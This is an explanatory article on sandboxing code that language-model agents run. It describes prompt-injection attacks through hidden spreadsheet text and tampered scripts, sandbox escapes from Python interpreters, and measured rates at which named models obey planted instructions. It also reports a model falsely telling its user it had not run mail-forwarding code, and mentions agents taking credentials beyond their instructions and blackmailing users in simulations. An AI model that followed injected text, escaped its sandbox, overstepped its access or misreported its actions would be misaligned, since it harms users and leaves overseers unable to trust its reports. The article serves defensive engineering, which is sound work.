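# Sandboxing the code that language-model agents run: restricted interpreters, static analysis, system-call records and audits

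## What happens when a language model runs code on a computer?

Sandboxing means running a program under limits on what it can read, change, contact or consume. Web browsers sandbox the scripts that websites send them, and phones sandbox apps. Language models have added another kind of program to confine, one that a model wrote a few seconds earlier for a single task and that often no person has read.

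A large language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists running code as its first example of such action. The code-execution tool is the part of the agent that takes the model's code, runs it and returns the output. The host is whatever the sandbox protects, which may be the whole computer or just one application process on it.

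### The agent loop

The basic cycle is short.

1. The user's request goes to the model, along with a description of the tools available.
2. The model writes either an answer or a piece of code, with a marker that distinguishes the code from ordinary prose.
3. The surrounding software passes the code to the code-execution tool, which runs it.
4. Whatever the program printed, or the error message it stopped with, goes back into the model's input as more text.
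5. The model writes again, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) described an early version of this cycle, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code and receives the results or errors as an "observation". *PyBench* (2024), a test of models on everyday coding tasks, used the same cycle with a default limit of ten steps. Commercial products have kept this design. In Anthropic's documentation for its code-execution tool, the model first decides whether code would help, then alternates between issuing commands and receiving results until it writes its reply.

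In a newer variant, an agent writes one program that calls all the tools it needs from inside a sandbox. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compares this with calling one tool at a time and reading each result before the next call. Using a single program gives the model, or a person watching it, fewer chances to look at an intermediate result and stop.

In either arrangement the model receives what a program printed, which can differ greatly from what the program did. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finance, law and consulting tasks in simulated offices where an attacker had tampered with some of the files. In one run, the user asked Anthropic's Opus 5 to use a helper script that the attacker had replaced. The replacement sent an unauthorised chat message but printed that the script was unavailable. Opus 5 concluded that the script had done nothing,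 never discovered the chat message, and completed the task with full marks.

Where it has been measured, running code has become a default way for agents to work. Yang and colleagues counted the tool calls of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 180 runs. Code execution made up 7,625 of 8,700 calls (87.6%) and appeared in 177 of the runs. The agent often wrote Python to search files and inspect spreadsheets, even though it had dedicated tools for spreadsheets, PDFs and mail. These figures come from one model on 15 underlying tasks, all of them under attack.

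Broader figures are less direct evidence. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public agent tools and estimated that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, which don't show how often agents called the tools. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public interface, though sampling by call gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps. In a later study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

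### Processes, accounts and the kernel

When the code-execution tool runs a Python program, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own area of memory. The process can compute freely within that memory, but it cannot access the disk or the network card directly. To use them, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory, processes and the network. The kernel checks the request against the rights of the user account the process belongs to, then either carries it out or returns an error. On Linux, the system call `openat` opens a file, `connect` opens a network connection and `execve` loads another program. Almost every effect a program has outside its own memory begins with a system call.

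The kernel normally decides whether a program can open a file by checking the account it runs under, regardless of the program's purpose. A program that someone starts to add up a column of figures can also read that person's private keys, because both belong to the same account. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program has because of the account or process it runs in, without anyone explicitly granting them. The alternative is to give the program one file that is already open and no way to open any others.

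Agents on personal computers usually start with a lot of ambient authority. Many of them reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. A local tool server "runs with your user account permissions", according to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The paper describes a running agent as a tree of processes, with the agent application at the root and tool servers, command shells and browsers below it. Each new process normally inherits the account of the process that started it, so the permissions pass down the tree.

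System calls happen while a program runs. A defender who wants to examine the program earlier has its source code, and the usual form for that examination is the abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of expressions and statements into which Python parses source code before running it. Here is a program of two lines:

```python
f = open("budget.csv")
print(f.read())
```

And here is its tree, with minor details left out:

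```text
Module
├── Assign
│   ├── target: Name "f"
│   └── value: Call
│       ├── function: Name "open"
│       └── argument: Constant "budget.csv"
└── Expression
    └── Call
        ├── function: Name "print"
        └── argument: Call
            └── function: Attribute "read"
                └── object: Name "f"
```

A checking program can walk through this tree and reject any source code that contains a call to the name `open`. A restricted interpreter, which refuses or does not implement operations that would reach the host, can also work from the tree and run only the kinds of node it supports. Opening the file therefore appears as a `Call` node before the program starts and as an `openat` system call while it runs. But the node contains only a name, and Python lets a program change what a name refers to.

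### A spreadsheet with hidden instructions

Suppose an analyst asks an agent on her work laptop to summarise a spreadsheet from a supplier. One cell contains white text on a white background, addressed to any model that might read it. The agent's first program loads the file and prints the cells, including the hidden text, and this output becomes part of the model's input.

The model now has the analyst's request and the supplier's text in a single stream. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model treats as instructions although its user did not give them. If the model goes along with the cell, the analyst has a compromised agent, one whose code serves an attacker's purpose. Its next program still summarises the figures. It also tries to do three other things:

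- read a credential file, in which a cloud service's software keeps the analyst's access key;
- open a network connection to a machine that the attacker controls;
- start another program.

PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, an account by a security company, describes a similar attack on a real product. Instructions hidden in white text on a white background in an imported dataset led a spreadsheet agent to send confidential figures to an outside server without asking the user. The agent inserted a spreadsheet formula, whereas the analyst's agent writes Python, but in both cases text in a cell leads to an outgoing request. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026, and Ramp said on 16 March that it had fixed it. Anthropic's Claude for Excel had a similar risk. It asked for the user's approval, but the prompt didn't show the dangerous formula. Anthropic added a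 warning that displays the full formula.

Yang and colleagues tested 12 models on 30 tasks each, with instructions planted in files or messages. On average, the models carried out the planted instructions in 23% of runs. Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did, while GLM 5.3 Flash did in 67% of runs. The evidence on spreadsheets is limited to five tasks with the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, which read the hidden text in three and followed it in two.

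The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because each model saw each attack only once and resistance to planted text did not carry over to planted programs. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, carried out the attack in all 15 tasks where the user pointed it to a helper script that an attacker had replaced and that needed no further input. In one of these tasks, it tried to read the file, got a decoding error, and ran it anyway. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), a report on another data theft by prompt injection, concluded that language models cannot solve the root causes themselves. On this evidence, a defence that depends on the model always recognising a bad instruction looks hard to justify.

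Now suppose the tool starts Python under the analyst's account with no sandbox (several widely used coding agents ship without an operating-system sandbox). The program opens the credential file, and the kernel returns its contents because the analyst's account owns the file. Next, the program connects to the network, which an ordinary laptop allows any of its owner's programs to do, and sends the key to another machine. Finally, it starts another program. The kernel creates a new process for it under the same account, and that process can keep running after the agent has finished.

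None of this exploits a flaw in Python or the operating system. The analyst's account had the right to make every request. The program then prints the totals, and the model turns them into a good summary for the analyst. The quality of that summary is a poor guide to what else happened. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score for the work itself, 0.877 out of 1, while 33% of the attacks on it succeeded.

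### Mistakes, injections and disobedience

The hidden cell is only one possible source of those three requests. A model can also write harmful code by mistake. For instance, while looking for a missing data file, it might search too many folders and print the credentials it finds. Stein cites errors by deployed agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

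A model can also exceed its instructions without an attacker. The analyst's agent might find that some figures are in a database it has no permission to use, and take her access key to get them. Stein's more dramatic example of misaligned behaviour, agents that blackmailed their users, comes from simulations, whereas the deleted databases were real.

It can be difficult to tell afterwards whether a model wrote a particular line because it was confused, deceived or disobedient, but a sandbox can work without that information. When the program tries to open the credential file, its request contains a path and some options, and the same rule blocks it in all three cases. The person who sets up the sandbox has to know what access the task requires. To summarize a spreadsheet, the program needs to read that one file and perhaps have somewhere to write the result.

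The origin of a harmful act affects how strong the sandbox has to be. A program that is harmful by mistake will usually stop with an error when the sandbox refuses an operation. An attacker may have studied the sandbox beforehand and prepared a sandbox escape, an action that takes effect outside the sandbox's limits. A model that keeps trying to finish its task receives each error message through the loop and can try something else. Rules about operations don't help much when the harmful act uses an operation that the task needs, such as writing to a shared folder.

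### Preventing, noticing and giving grounds for trust

One way to prevent the attack is to refuse the program's request for the credential file. Restricted interpreters do this inside the language, operating-system sandboxes do it at the system call, and virtual machines do it by giving the program a separate kernel and only the files it needs. An egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that sandboxed code may contact, can stop the connection to the attacker's machine. Static analysis also aims at prevention, but it has to predict what the program will do from its text or compiled form, without running it.

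Human approval is another preventive measure. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software around the model, describes permission tiers in which an agent can read freely, edit and test inside an isolated workspace, and access the network, use credentials or deploy code only after a person agrees. But people tire of approving actions, or come to trust the agent. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a different style of supervision, and it may be, but an interruption comes too late if a program has already read and sent a credential file.

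Detecting what a program does is a separate task, handled by execution telemetry, which records the running program's system calls, processes, files and connections. On Linux these records often come from eBPF, which runs small verified programs inside the kernel and can in some configurations block events as well as record them. A record would not have protected the analyst's key, but she could have learned from it that she needed to cancel the key.

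An agent's own account of what it ran cannot replace a record of what happened on the computer. In one run that Yang and colleagues describe, Sonnet 5 executed an attacker's script, read its source code some steps later and recognised the danger. In its final answer, it told the user that it had not executed the part that forwards mail, but the forwarded message was in the mailbox.

The remaining job is to give people outside the developer's company a reason to believe that the prevention works. A customer or regulator who reads that an agent "runs in a sandbox" cannot tell from that whether the sandbox is secure. Outside tests and audits address that problem, as do published reports of flaws and their fixes.

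Developers publish little about how they sandbox, log and test their agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. They found a sandbox or virtual machine documented for nine, detailed traces of the agent's actions for ten, and third-party testing for three. They tested none of the products, so some of the other 21 agents may have sandboxes that their developers never described, but customers would have no grounds for relying on that protection.

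## How does a restricted Python interpreter limit a program?

When a Python program opens a file, the standard interpreter, CPython, looks up the name `open` and runs the C code behind it, which makes the `openat` system call. A restricted interpreter stops this sequence before it reaches the kernel. It needs no operating system support, so a developer can add one to an application by installing a library.

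Designs restrict a program at different points. RestrictedPython rewrites the program and then lets CPython run it. Hugging Face's LocalPythonExecutor evaluates the program's syntax tree itself and never passes the program to CPython's compiler. Monty is a new interpreter with no code that opens files or network connections for a program. Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly, a format whose programs can call only the outside functions that their host environment supplies.

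### RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython was developed for Zope, a Python web server, long before language models wrote code. It let websites run scripts that their users added through the browser. Python normally runs source code in two steps. The `compile` function turns the source into bytecode, the compact instructions that the interpreter executes, and `exec` then runs the bytecode. RestrictedPython replaces `compile` with its own function, `compile_restricted`.

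1. It parses the source code into an AST.
2. It visits every node. Each type of node has a rule that allows, changes or refuses it, and `compile_restricted` refuses any type that has no rule.
3. It replaces attribute reads, item reads and writes with calls to guard functions.
4. It gives the changed tree to CPython, which produces the bytecode in the usual way.

A shortened example from RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* starts with this function:

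```python
def f(x):
    x.foo = x.foo + x[0]
```

After the rewriting, it looks roughly like this:

```python
def f(x):
    _write_(x).foo = _getattr_(x, "foo") + _getitem_(x, 0)
```

The rewritten program passes the object and the name `"foo"` to `_getattr_` instead of reading `x.foo` directly, and `_getattr_` returns the attribute or raises an error. Before the program changes an object, it passes the object to the guard `_write_`, which returns it only if the program may change it. The default version of `_getattr_` blocks any attribute whose name begins with an underscore, because Python uses such names for attributes that can give a program access to the interpreter's internals. It also blocks the `format` method of strings, because a format template can contain attribute lookups that the rewriting misses, since they are part of a string.

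Rewriting alone leaves every library call available. The application also has to choose which names the program can use, by passing a dictionary of them to `exec`. RestrictedPython supplies a ready-made set of names, `safe_builtins`, which leaves out `open` and `__import__`, the function that runs when a program imports a module. A program that tries to import the `os` module under this set stops with an error.

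Much of the protection therefore depends on a policy that the application's developer writes. *Basic usage* explains that even a `for` loop needs a name that the developer must define. A developer can easily supply a weak guard. In the documentation's demonstration of printing, the guard for attribute reads is Python's `getattr`, which blocks nothing. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a developer who copied it into a real application would leave attribute reads unprotected.

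According to its project page, RestrictedPython (2026) "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment", but a tool that helps a developer build one. Its maintainers use "sandbox" more strictly than the broad sense of any mechanism that limits a running program.

The guards control what a program can access but don't limit how long it runs, so an endless loop would continue until the application stopped it. Because the bytecode runs in the application's own process, the application needs some outside means of stopping the loop.

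The project also has to keep up with every change to Python. For each new version, RestrictedPython's *Contributing* tells maintainers to read the list of changes, compare the grammars, and write rules and tests for new node types. RestrictedPython refuses unknown node types by default, so a feature the maintainers overlook is usually blocked. This default doesn't catch a new part added to an existing node type, which is why someone has to read the list. In May 2026 the maintainers allowed the package to run on Python 3.15, with a warning that nobody had yet done a security audit for that version.

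### LocalPythonExecutor

Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for building agents that write their actions as Python code, includes an interpreter called LocalPythonExecutor to run that code. The interpreter is a Python program that runs inside the application's process and executes the model's code one syntax-tree node at a time. At an `Assign` node, it evaluates the right-hand side and stores the value under the variable's name. At a `Call` node, it finds the function, checks whether the program may use it, evaluates the arguments and makes the call. The program stops with an error if it uses an operation that the interpreter doesn't implement.

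The interpreter lets a program import only the modules on an allowlist. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for the older version 1.13.0, lists 11 standard modules that are allowed by default, including `math`, `datetime`, `re` and `random`. The developer can authorise others. The interpreter has to check more than the `import` statement, because some harmless modules hold references to dangerous ones. For instance, `random` keeps a reference to `os`, which can start programs, so the interpreter refuses attempts to reach `os` through `random`. In a later post, Hugging Face described a further layer that inspects every value an operation returns and blocks dangerous functions and modules.

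Because the executor handles every operation, it can also count operations. It stops a `while` loop after 1 million iterations. The cap on all operations is 10 million, according to the notes in *python executor*, a program that wraps LocalPythonExecutor. The current version adds a default time limit of 30 seconds and cuts printed output at 50,000 characters.

These checks apply only to the nodes of the model's program. When the program calls a function from an authorised library, ordinary CPython runs that function with all the application's rights, and the executor checks no more nodes until the function returns. The tutorial's example is Pillow, an image library. A developer who authorises Pillow so that an agent can resize pictures also lets the agent save them, and a short loop of permitted calls could fill the disk.

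Hugging Face has become much more cautious in its security claims. The tutorial for version 1.13.0 called the executor a "first layer of security" and reported no damage in any use so far, but acknowledged that it was not completely secure. The current reference, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, states, "It is not a security sandbox". Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, warns developers that the executor can be bypassed and that they must not run untrusted code in it. He recommends a container, a cloud sandbox or Pyodide instead.

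The executor still protects against accidents, such as a model writing an endless loop or importing a module it doesn't need. But the analyst's agent has read a supplier's spreadsheet, so the warning about untrusted code applies to the code it writes next.

### Monty

Pydantic, a company known for its Python data-validation library, built Monty to run code that a language model wrote and nobody reviewed. Monty is written in Rust and shares no components with CPython. It parses a program, compiles it to Monty's own bytecode and runs that. The case for Monty in Pydantic's *Security Model* is that the interpreter has no operation that opens a file, reads an environment variable, makes a connection or starts a process, so a program can't do any of these directly. The program also can't call compiled C code, which is how most Python libraries access the machine.

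By default, the two exceptions are reading the clock, which lets a program measure how long things take, and drawing random numbers seeded by the operating system. A developer can freeze the clock and fix the seed.

#### Host functions

A sandbox with no contact with the outside is of little use to an agent, so Monty lets the application lend functions to the program. In Pydantic's example, the application has a function that looks up prices:

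```python
def get_price(sku):
    return {"A1": 3.5, "B2": 12.0}[sku]

session.feed_run(
    "get_price('B2') * 2",
    external_lookup={"get_price": get_price},
)
```

The program is the single line in quotation marks. It runs like this:

1. Monty reaches the name `get_price`, which the program hasn't defined, and requests it from the host.
2. The host finds the name in `external_lookup` and answers that it is a function.
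3. When the program calls it, Monty suspends the program and sends the host the function's name and the argument `'B2'`.
4. The host runs the real `get_price` in its own process, with its own rights, and sends back 12.0.
5. Monty resumes the program, which multiplies the result by two and returns 24.0.

The function stays outside the sandbox, and only data crosses the boundary. If a program tries to pass out something that isn't plain data, such as a function or class it has defined, the host receives a text description of it. The application can also save a suspended program, answer its request later, for example after a person approves it, and resume the program in a different process. The saved program includes its own resource limits, and Monty doesn't check who produced it, so the application must store it where an attacker can't alter it.

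An application can also give the program access to objects. The developer lists the attributes the program may read and the methods it may call, and both lists are empty by default. In Pydantic's example, the program can read a bank account's balance and withdraw money, but it can't close the account. Each permitted method runs on the host with the same rights as a host function.

#### Files

File access uses the same pattern of suspending and answering. The application can mount a directory by giving it a made-up path inside the sandbox, such as `/data`. A mount can be read-only, read-write, or an overlay, which keeps the program's changes in memory and discards them when the run ends.

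Paths are the difficult part of any such scheme. A program can use `..` to climb to a parent directory, or follow a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. A sandbox that checks a path and then opens it can also open a different location from the one it checked, if something swaps a directory in between. Monty opens the mounted directory once, at the start, and performs each later operation relative to that open directory, so no step of following a path can leave it. Pydantic's *Worker execution* explains that a program with write access can rename things, so it could redirect a path that the host looked up afresh each time. Monty also refuses links with absolute targets, and overlay mounts refuse all links.

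#### Worker processes

According to Pydantic (2026), hostile input can always trigger some memory failures in Monty, such as exhausting the stack. The Python package therefore runs the interpreter in separate worker processes, so that a crash kills a worker and leaves the application running. The application keeps a pool of workers, and each session checks one out.

Many applications keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, so workers start with none set. An attacker who took over a worker would not find those credentials in its memory. The host also treats every message from a worker as untrusted, limits how much memory it will use to decode one, and discards any worker that breaks the protocol.

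A compromised worker could still see the next user's data. The pool replaces each worker after 1,000 checkouts by default, and Pydantic advises setting this to 1 when users don't trust each other. A service that kept the default would be relying on the interpreter alone to keep its customers' data separate.

The worker is an ordinary process running under the application's account. Monty doesn't put it in a container or virtual machine, or filter its system calls. The Python program has no ambient authority, but the worker interpreting it has the account's permissions. If an attacker found a flaw that let them run machine code in the worker, that code could open the analyst's credential file.

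#### Resource limits

A program can do damage without accessing anything outside the interpreter, by using up memory or never finishing. Monty's main limits apply to different quantities, and most of them reset. In the names of these limits, a "feed" is one piece of code submitted to a session.

| Limit | What it bounds | When the count restarts |
|---|---|---|
| `max_memory` | Memory that the worker requests | Never, since it tracks memory in use |
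| `max_feed_duration_secs` | Execution time of one piece of code | At the next piece of code |
| `max_turn_duration_secs` | Execution time between two answers from the host | At each answer |
| `max_suspensions` | Number of requests to the host | At the next checkout |
| `request_timeout` | Clock time that the host waits for the worker | At each answer |

Execution time excludes time the program spends waiting for the host. If Monty can predict that an operation will exceed the memory limit, it refuses the operation before trying to allocate the memory. In an example from Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, a program with a budget of ten million bytes gets an error when it tries to create a list of 100 million items. A program can catch the error for too much recursion and continue, but it can't do this with memory and time errors, according to Pydantic's *Resource limits*.

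Some limits restart their counts, which leaves gaps that the developer has to close. A program that makes quick host calls in a loop resets `request_timeout` with each call, so only the limits on the whole feed and on suspensions will end it. Local workers have no `request_timeout` unless the developer sets one. If an agent submits one program per step, the time limits restart at each step, so the application has to track the session's total time itself. An older limit, `max_duration`, did add up time across a session. File operations on a mount run in the host and aren't covered by these time limits, so a network drive that stops responding can hold up a program indefinitely.

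There is a little independent evidence that the limits work, from one short investigation of an older version. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had a coding agent examine the release current in May and reported that the limits on time, memory, allocations and recursion all appeared to work as advertised.

### Pyodide

Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly, so the limits on a program come from WebAssembly rather than from changes to the interpreter. Browser makers designed WebAssembly so that a web page could run compiled code without endangering the visitor's computer. A WebAssembly module can read and write only its own block of memory. It has no instruction for making a system call, so to do anything outside its memory it has to call a function that the surrounding JavaScript program gave it.

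The JavaScript runtime therefore determines what a Python program in Pyodide can do. In a browser tab, the program can do roughly what any web page can. It can send requests to other sites, within the browser's rules, but it can't browse the user's disk. In Node.js, a runtime for servers, JavaScript ordinarily has all the rights of the account that started it. Pyodide lets Python code use JavaScript objects, so by default a Python program can do much of what the JavaScript around it can, and it is far less confined in Node.js than in a browser.

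Agent frameworks usually pair it with Deno, a JavaScript runtime that gives a program no access to files, the network or other processes unless the person starting the program allows it. Roucher lists this combination among the sandboxes that smolagents supports. DSPy, a framework for building software out of calls to language models, runs its Python interpreter the same way.

DSPy now stops Deno from searching for configuration files when the sandbox starts. Deno normally looks in the current directory and the directories above it, and a configuration file there could have redirected DSPy to a different copy of Pyodide. The precaution makes sense for an agent that edits project files, since one program could otherwise influence the sandbox that confines the next.

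Pyodide doesn't have Monty's limits on execution time built in, so the application has to stop the worker or the whole runtime from outside. However, a memory error in CPython's C code, or in a library compiled alongside it, stays inside the module's block of memory, so an attacker who exploited one would still need a way through the runtime.

### One file read in all four

Take the analyst's program from earlier, which opens `budget.csv` and prints it, and suppose first that the application has granted nothing.

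RestrictedPython leaves the ordinary call to `open` unchanged and rewrites `.read` as a call to `_getattr_`. When CPython runs the program, it looks for `open` among the names that the application supplied. If the application supplied `safe_builtins`, `open` is missing and the program ends with a `NameError`. LocalPythonExecutor reaches the `Call` node, finds no `open` among its permitted functions and raises its own error. Both stop the program before any system call is made for the file.

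Monty has an `open` function, which suspends the program and produces a description of the operation, including the path. The host then looks for a mount that covers the path. If there is none, the program receives a `PermissionError`. Pydantic points out that the error comes from the missing mount, not from a check on the path.

Pyodide runs the most of the original chain. It executes CPython's real file-handling code, down to the C library, but that library is a WebAssembly version that uses a file system held in the module's memory. Nobody has put `budget.csv` there, so the program gets the same error as for any missing file.

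Suppose the analyst wants the program to read the budget but not her credential file. With Monty, the application mounts a directory that contains only the budget. The host process then opens the file relative to that directory and passes its contents to the worker. With Pyodide, the application can copy only the budget into the module's memory before the program starts.

RestrictedPython has no comparable middle option. If the developer adds the real `open` to the permitted names, the program can open every file that the application can, because the guards check access to attributes and items but not the path in a call. To allow only certain files, the developer has to write a narrower function. Developers using LocalPythonExecutor face the same choice, and broad access is more tempting there because an agent that works on spreadsheets will usually need pandas, the usual Python library for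 tables. Pandas can open files itself, so authorising it to read the budget also makes the credential file readable.

### Libraries and language features

Each design gives up some of what makes Python attractive to a model that learned from ordinary Python code.

| Design | Language | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| RestrictedPython | A subset of CPython, with no names that begin with an underscore | Any library on the host that the application permits |
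| LocalPythonExecutor | The operations that its developers have implemented | A short list of standard modules, plus any that the developer authorises |
| Monty | A smaller subset, modelled on CPython 3.14 | A fixed set of standard modules and no third-party packages |
| Pyodide | Nearly all of CPython | Pure Python packages, and compiled ones that someone has built for WebAssembly |

RestrictedPython supports only CPython, from version 3.10 to 3.14. Its rewriting of code also causes minor problems. Plex Plugin Docs' *Sandbox & Code Execution* describes how the Plex media server confined its plug-ins. It notes that `a.b += c` fails to compile, although `a.b = a.b + c` works, and that guard functions cause some unusual error messages.

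Monty supports only as much of Python as a model needs to write its programs. It omits the `del` statement and user-defined exception classes, among other features, and Pydantic's *The Python Subset* describes the gaps as deliberate. *Python language / parser* lists metaclasses among the unsupported syntax that the parser rejects before any of the program runs. Failing this early helps because the model gets the error message with nothing half done and can rewrite the code, but it still uses a step of the agent loop. DSPy tries to avoid such steps by keeping a description of its interpreter's constraints that the code-writing part of an agent can read in advance.

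The lack of third-party packages is a bigger limitation. An agent on Monty can split up a CSV file, which is plain text, but it can't use pandas or a library for Excel workbooks. The application can offer a host function that reads a workbook and returns its cells, but the host process then parses an untrusted file outside the sandbox, where a flaw in the parser would do more damage. Pyodide can parse workbooks inside the sandbox because its developers have built packages including pandas for WebAssembly. But it can't start other programs or use ordinary network sockets, which rules out many tools that a coding agent relies on.

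### The case for an interpreter-level sandbox

Pydantic's main argument is that a missing capability is safer than a blocked one. A program under an operating-system sandbox can still try to open the credential file, and its safety depends on someone having written the blocking rule correctly. Monty, when granted nothing, gives the program no way to open the file, so there is no rule to get wrong. This is a strong argument about the Python program, and it explains why Monty inspires more confidence than LocalPythonExecutor, which starts with real Python objects and has to find every dangerous path among them. The argument is weaker for the interpreter itself, because a missing capability protects the host only while Monty's own code works as intended. Pydantic tells reviewers that this depends mostly on memory management and the boundary around mounts. It also pays bounties to people who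 find a way out, which suggests that it doesn't consider the design sufficient on its own.

The interpreter is also easy to set up. Installing the Python package installs the worker program too, and the developer needs no administrator rights, container service or cloud account. It starts quickly, which helps when an agent runs many short programs. This convenience improves security if the developer would otherwise use no sandbox.

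The interpreter can also express a request in the task's terms. At the system-call level, a price lookup might appear as a connection to a database server. With Monty, the application receives the lookup as `get_price('B2')` and can check whether this user may see product `'B2'`.

Everything then depends on what the application lends. Pydantic concedes that it can guarantee only that a program reaches nothing the developer didn't hand over. A host function that accepts any path or any web address is, in its words, "an unconstrained filesystem or network primitive that you wrote". Compare two functions that would both let an agent read the budget:

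```python
def read_file(path):
    return open(path).read()

def read_budget():
    return open("budget.csv").read()
```

If the host provides `read_file`, the injected program calls it with the path of the credential file. Monty suspends the program, the host opens the file with the analyst's rights, and the program receives the contents as an ordinary result. The sandbox has worked as designed, but the program now has the analyst's key. `read_budget` gives the program no argument to misuse. A general function for fetching web pages is also dangerous, because a program can send the stolen figures out by putting them in the address it requests.

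Developers are under steady pressure to write a broad import allowlist, since it covers the next task as well as the current one. *Autonomous AI Agents*, guidance on smolagents from the security consultancy NCC Group, advises against widening the allowlist. It recommends limiting the model's Python to logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools, and routing any database or internet access through a specific tool with its own constraints.

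The protection a narrow function offers depends on the interpreter's design. Monty gives the program only the function's name and, later, the result of the call. RestrictedPython and LocalPythonExecutor give the program the function itself, as a live Python object in the same process as the application's secrets, so their guards have to stop the program from doing anything with it except calling it. These guards have sometimes failed. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records an escape from LocalPythonExecutor in smolagents 1.14.0 through modules and functions that the allowlist permitted.

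## Why have restricted interpreters been escaped?

The attack on LocalPythonExecutor used modules and functions that the executor permitted. Someone checking the allowlist item by item might have found nothing wrong with it, because in Python the danger often lies in what code can reach through an object.

### Objects as points, attributes as links

A running Python program can be modelled as a graph in which each object is a point. An arrow goes from one object to another if a program that holds the first can get the second from it by reading an attribute, looking up an item or calling a function. Some objects are dangerous in themselves, such as the function that opens files, and these form the set H, for host. The sandbox starts the program with a set of granted objects, G, and its guards cut some of the arrows.

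We find R, the set of everything the program can reach, by starting with G and adding each object that an uncut arrow leads to from something already in the set, until there is nothing new to add. The sandbox is safe only if R and H have no object in common.

Here is a small case in which the sandbox grants one object, A, and the developer has cut two arrows:

```text
A ───> B ──✕──> host
│
└────> C ───> D ──✕──> host
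       │
       └────> E ──────> host
```

The first round adds B and C, the second adds D and E, and the third adds the host. The developer found and cut two of the three dangerous arrows, but R still contains the host. At most, those cuts make an attacker take longer to find the remaining route.

Large graphs make this worse. Suppose there are 200 dangerous arrows, and a careful developer has a 99.5% chance of handling each one correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of handling all 200 correctly is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real guards usually cut many arrows with one rule, so the mistakes aren't independent, and a single wrong rule can leave many related arrows in place.

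Python has an unusual number of links between objects because it lets programs examine themselves while they run. A function links to the global names of the module that defined it, an object links to its class, and an error links to a record of the functions that were running when it occurred. Debuggers and testing tools depend on these links, so CPython can't drop them without breaking those tools.

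The graph also keeps growing. Approving a library adds its objects and everything it has imported, which is how `random` led to `os`. A new version of Python can add attributes that the guards' author never saw, and new syntax can let a program obtain an object without passing through the existing guards. A running program can also add arrows if the sandbox lets it change an object that the guards rely on.

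### rexec and Bastion

CPython once came with its own sandbox. *Restricted Execution*, a chapter of the old Python library manual, describes a "padded cell" in which trusted code, called the supervisor, ran untrusted code with limited permissions. The `rexec` module created the cell, and `Bastion` gave the code inside it restricted access to particular objects. The supervisor could replace `open` with a version that opened files only for reading, or one that treated a single directory as the root of the file system.

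The interpreter ran code in restricted mode if the code used any dictionary of built-in functions other than the standard one. Restricted mode removed links between objects by blocking access to certain attributes, including the one that links a function to its module's global names.

Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the modules to run small programs embedded in web pages. In *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, Reifschneider warned users of the PostgreSQL database that its Python extension appeared to depend on `rexec`, which was about to disappear.

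Python 2.2 introduced new-style classes, which brought built-in types and user-defined classes into one system and gave programs new routes from an object to its class and beyond. On 6 January 2003, Python's creator announced in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* that he was disabling the rexec and Bastion modules (van Rossum, 2003). He wrote that there had been reports of serious security problems since version 2.2 and that the project did not have the resources to fix them. Earlier versions had known problems too, but he called the new holes "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through". Release notes reproduced in *Secure Python* (Lundh, 2006) show both modules disabled in a test release of Python 2.3 on 19 February.

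Neglect was one reason. According to a notice quoted in *Security and the rexec module* (Germano, 2003), nobody had ever audited `rexec` exhaustively or updated it for new-style classes. A project with more people might have closed the holes in version 2.2, but it would have had to review the graph again for each later version.

### Three years of pysandbox

Victor Stinner, a CPython developer, put in the sustained effort that `rexec` had lacked. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) describes his three years of work on a sandbox for CPython and why he gave up. He started from a sandbox by a developer called Tav, who had challenged Python's core developers to break it. They quickly did, but Stinner thought the idea could work with more protections, and he hoped eventually to put the result into CPython itself.

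According to *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011), pysandbox used an allowlist for built-in functions but a blocklist for the attributes of objects. Unlike an allowlist, a blocklist permits whatever its author forgot to list, so pysandbox left open any dangerous attribute that Stinner hadn't thought of.

Stinner released version 1.0 of his sandbox in June 2010. It ran code for a chat bot on a French Python channel, where the most active users were people trying to break it. The first flaw appeared after three months. It let a program alter the dictionary of built-in functions and, through it, the sandbox's protections. Stinner blocked the common ways of changing a dictionary, but someone found another way he had missed. More problems came to light seven months later. He also removed the time limit, because it could not interrupt long calculations in functions written in C.

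In autumn 2013, participants in a security challenge targeting pysandbox found two flaws in less than a day. One let an attacker follow links from an error to the record of running functions, and from there to the trusted code's global names. The other let an attacker read lines from any file on the disk through the error messages of a permitted built-in function that compiles source code.

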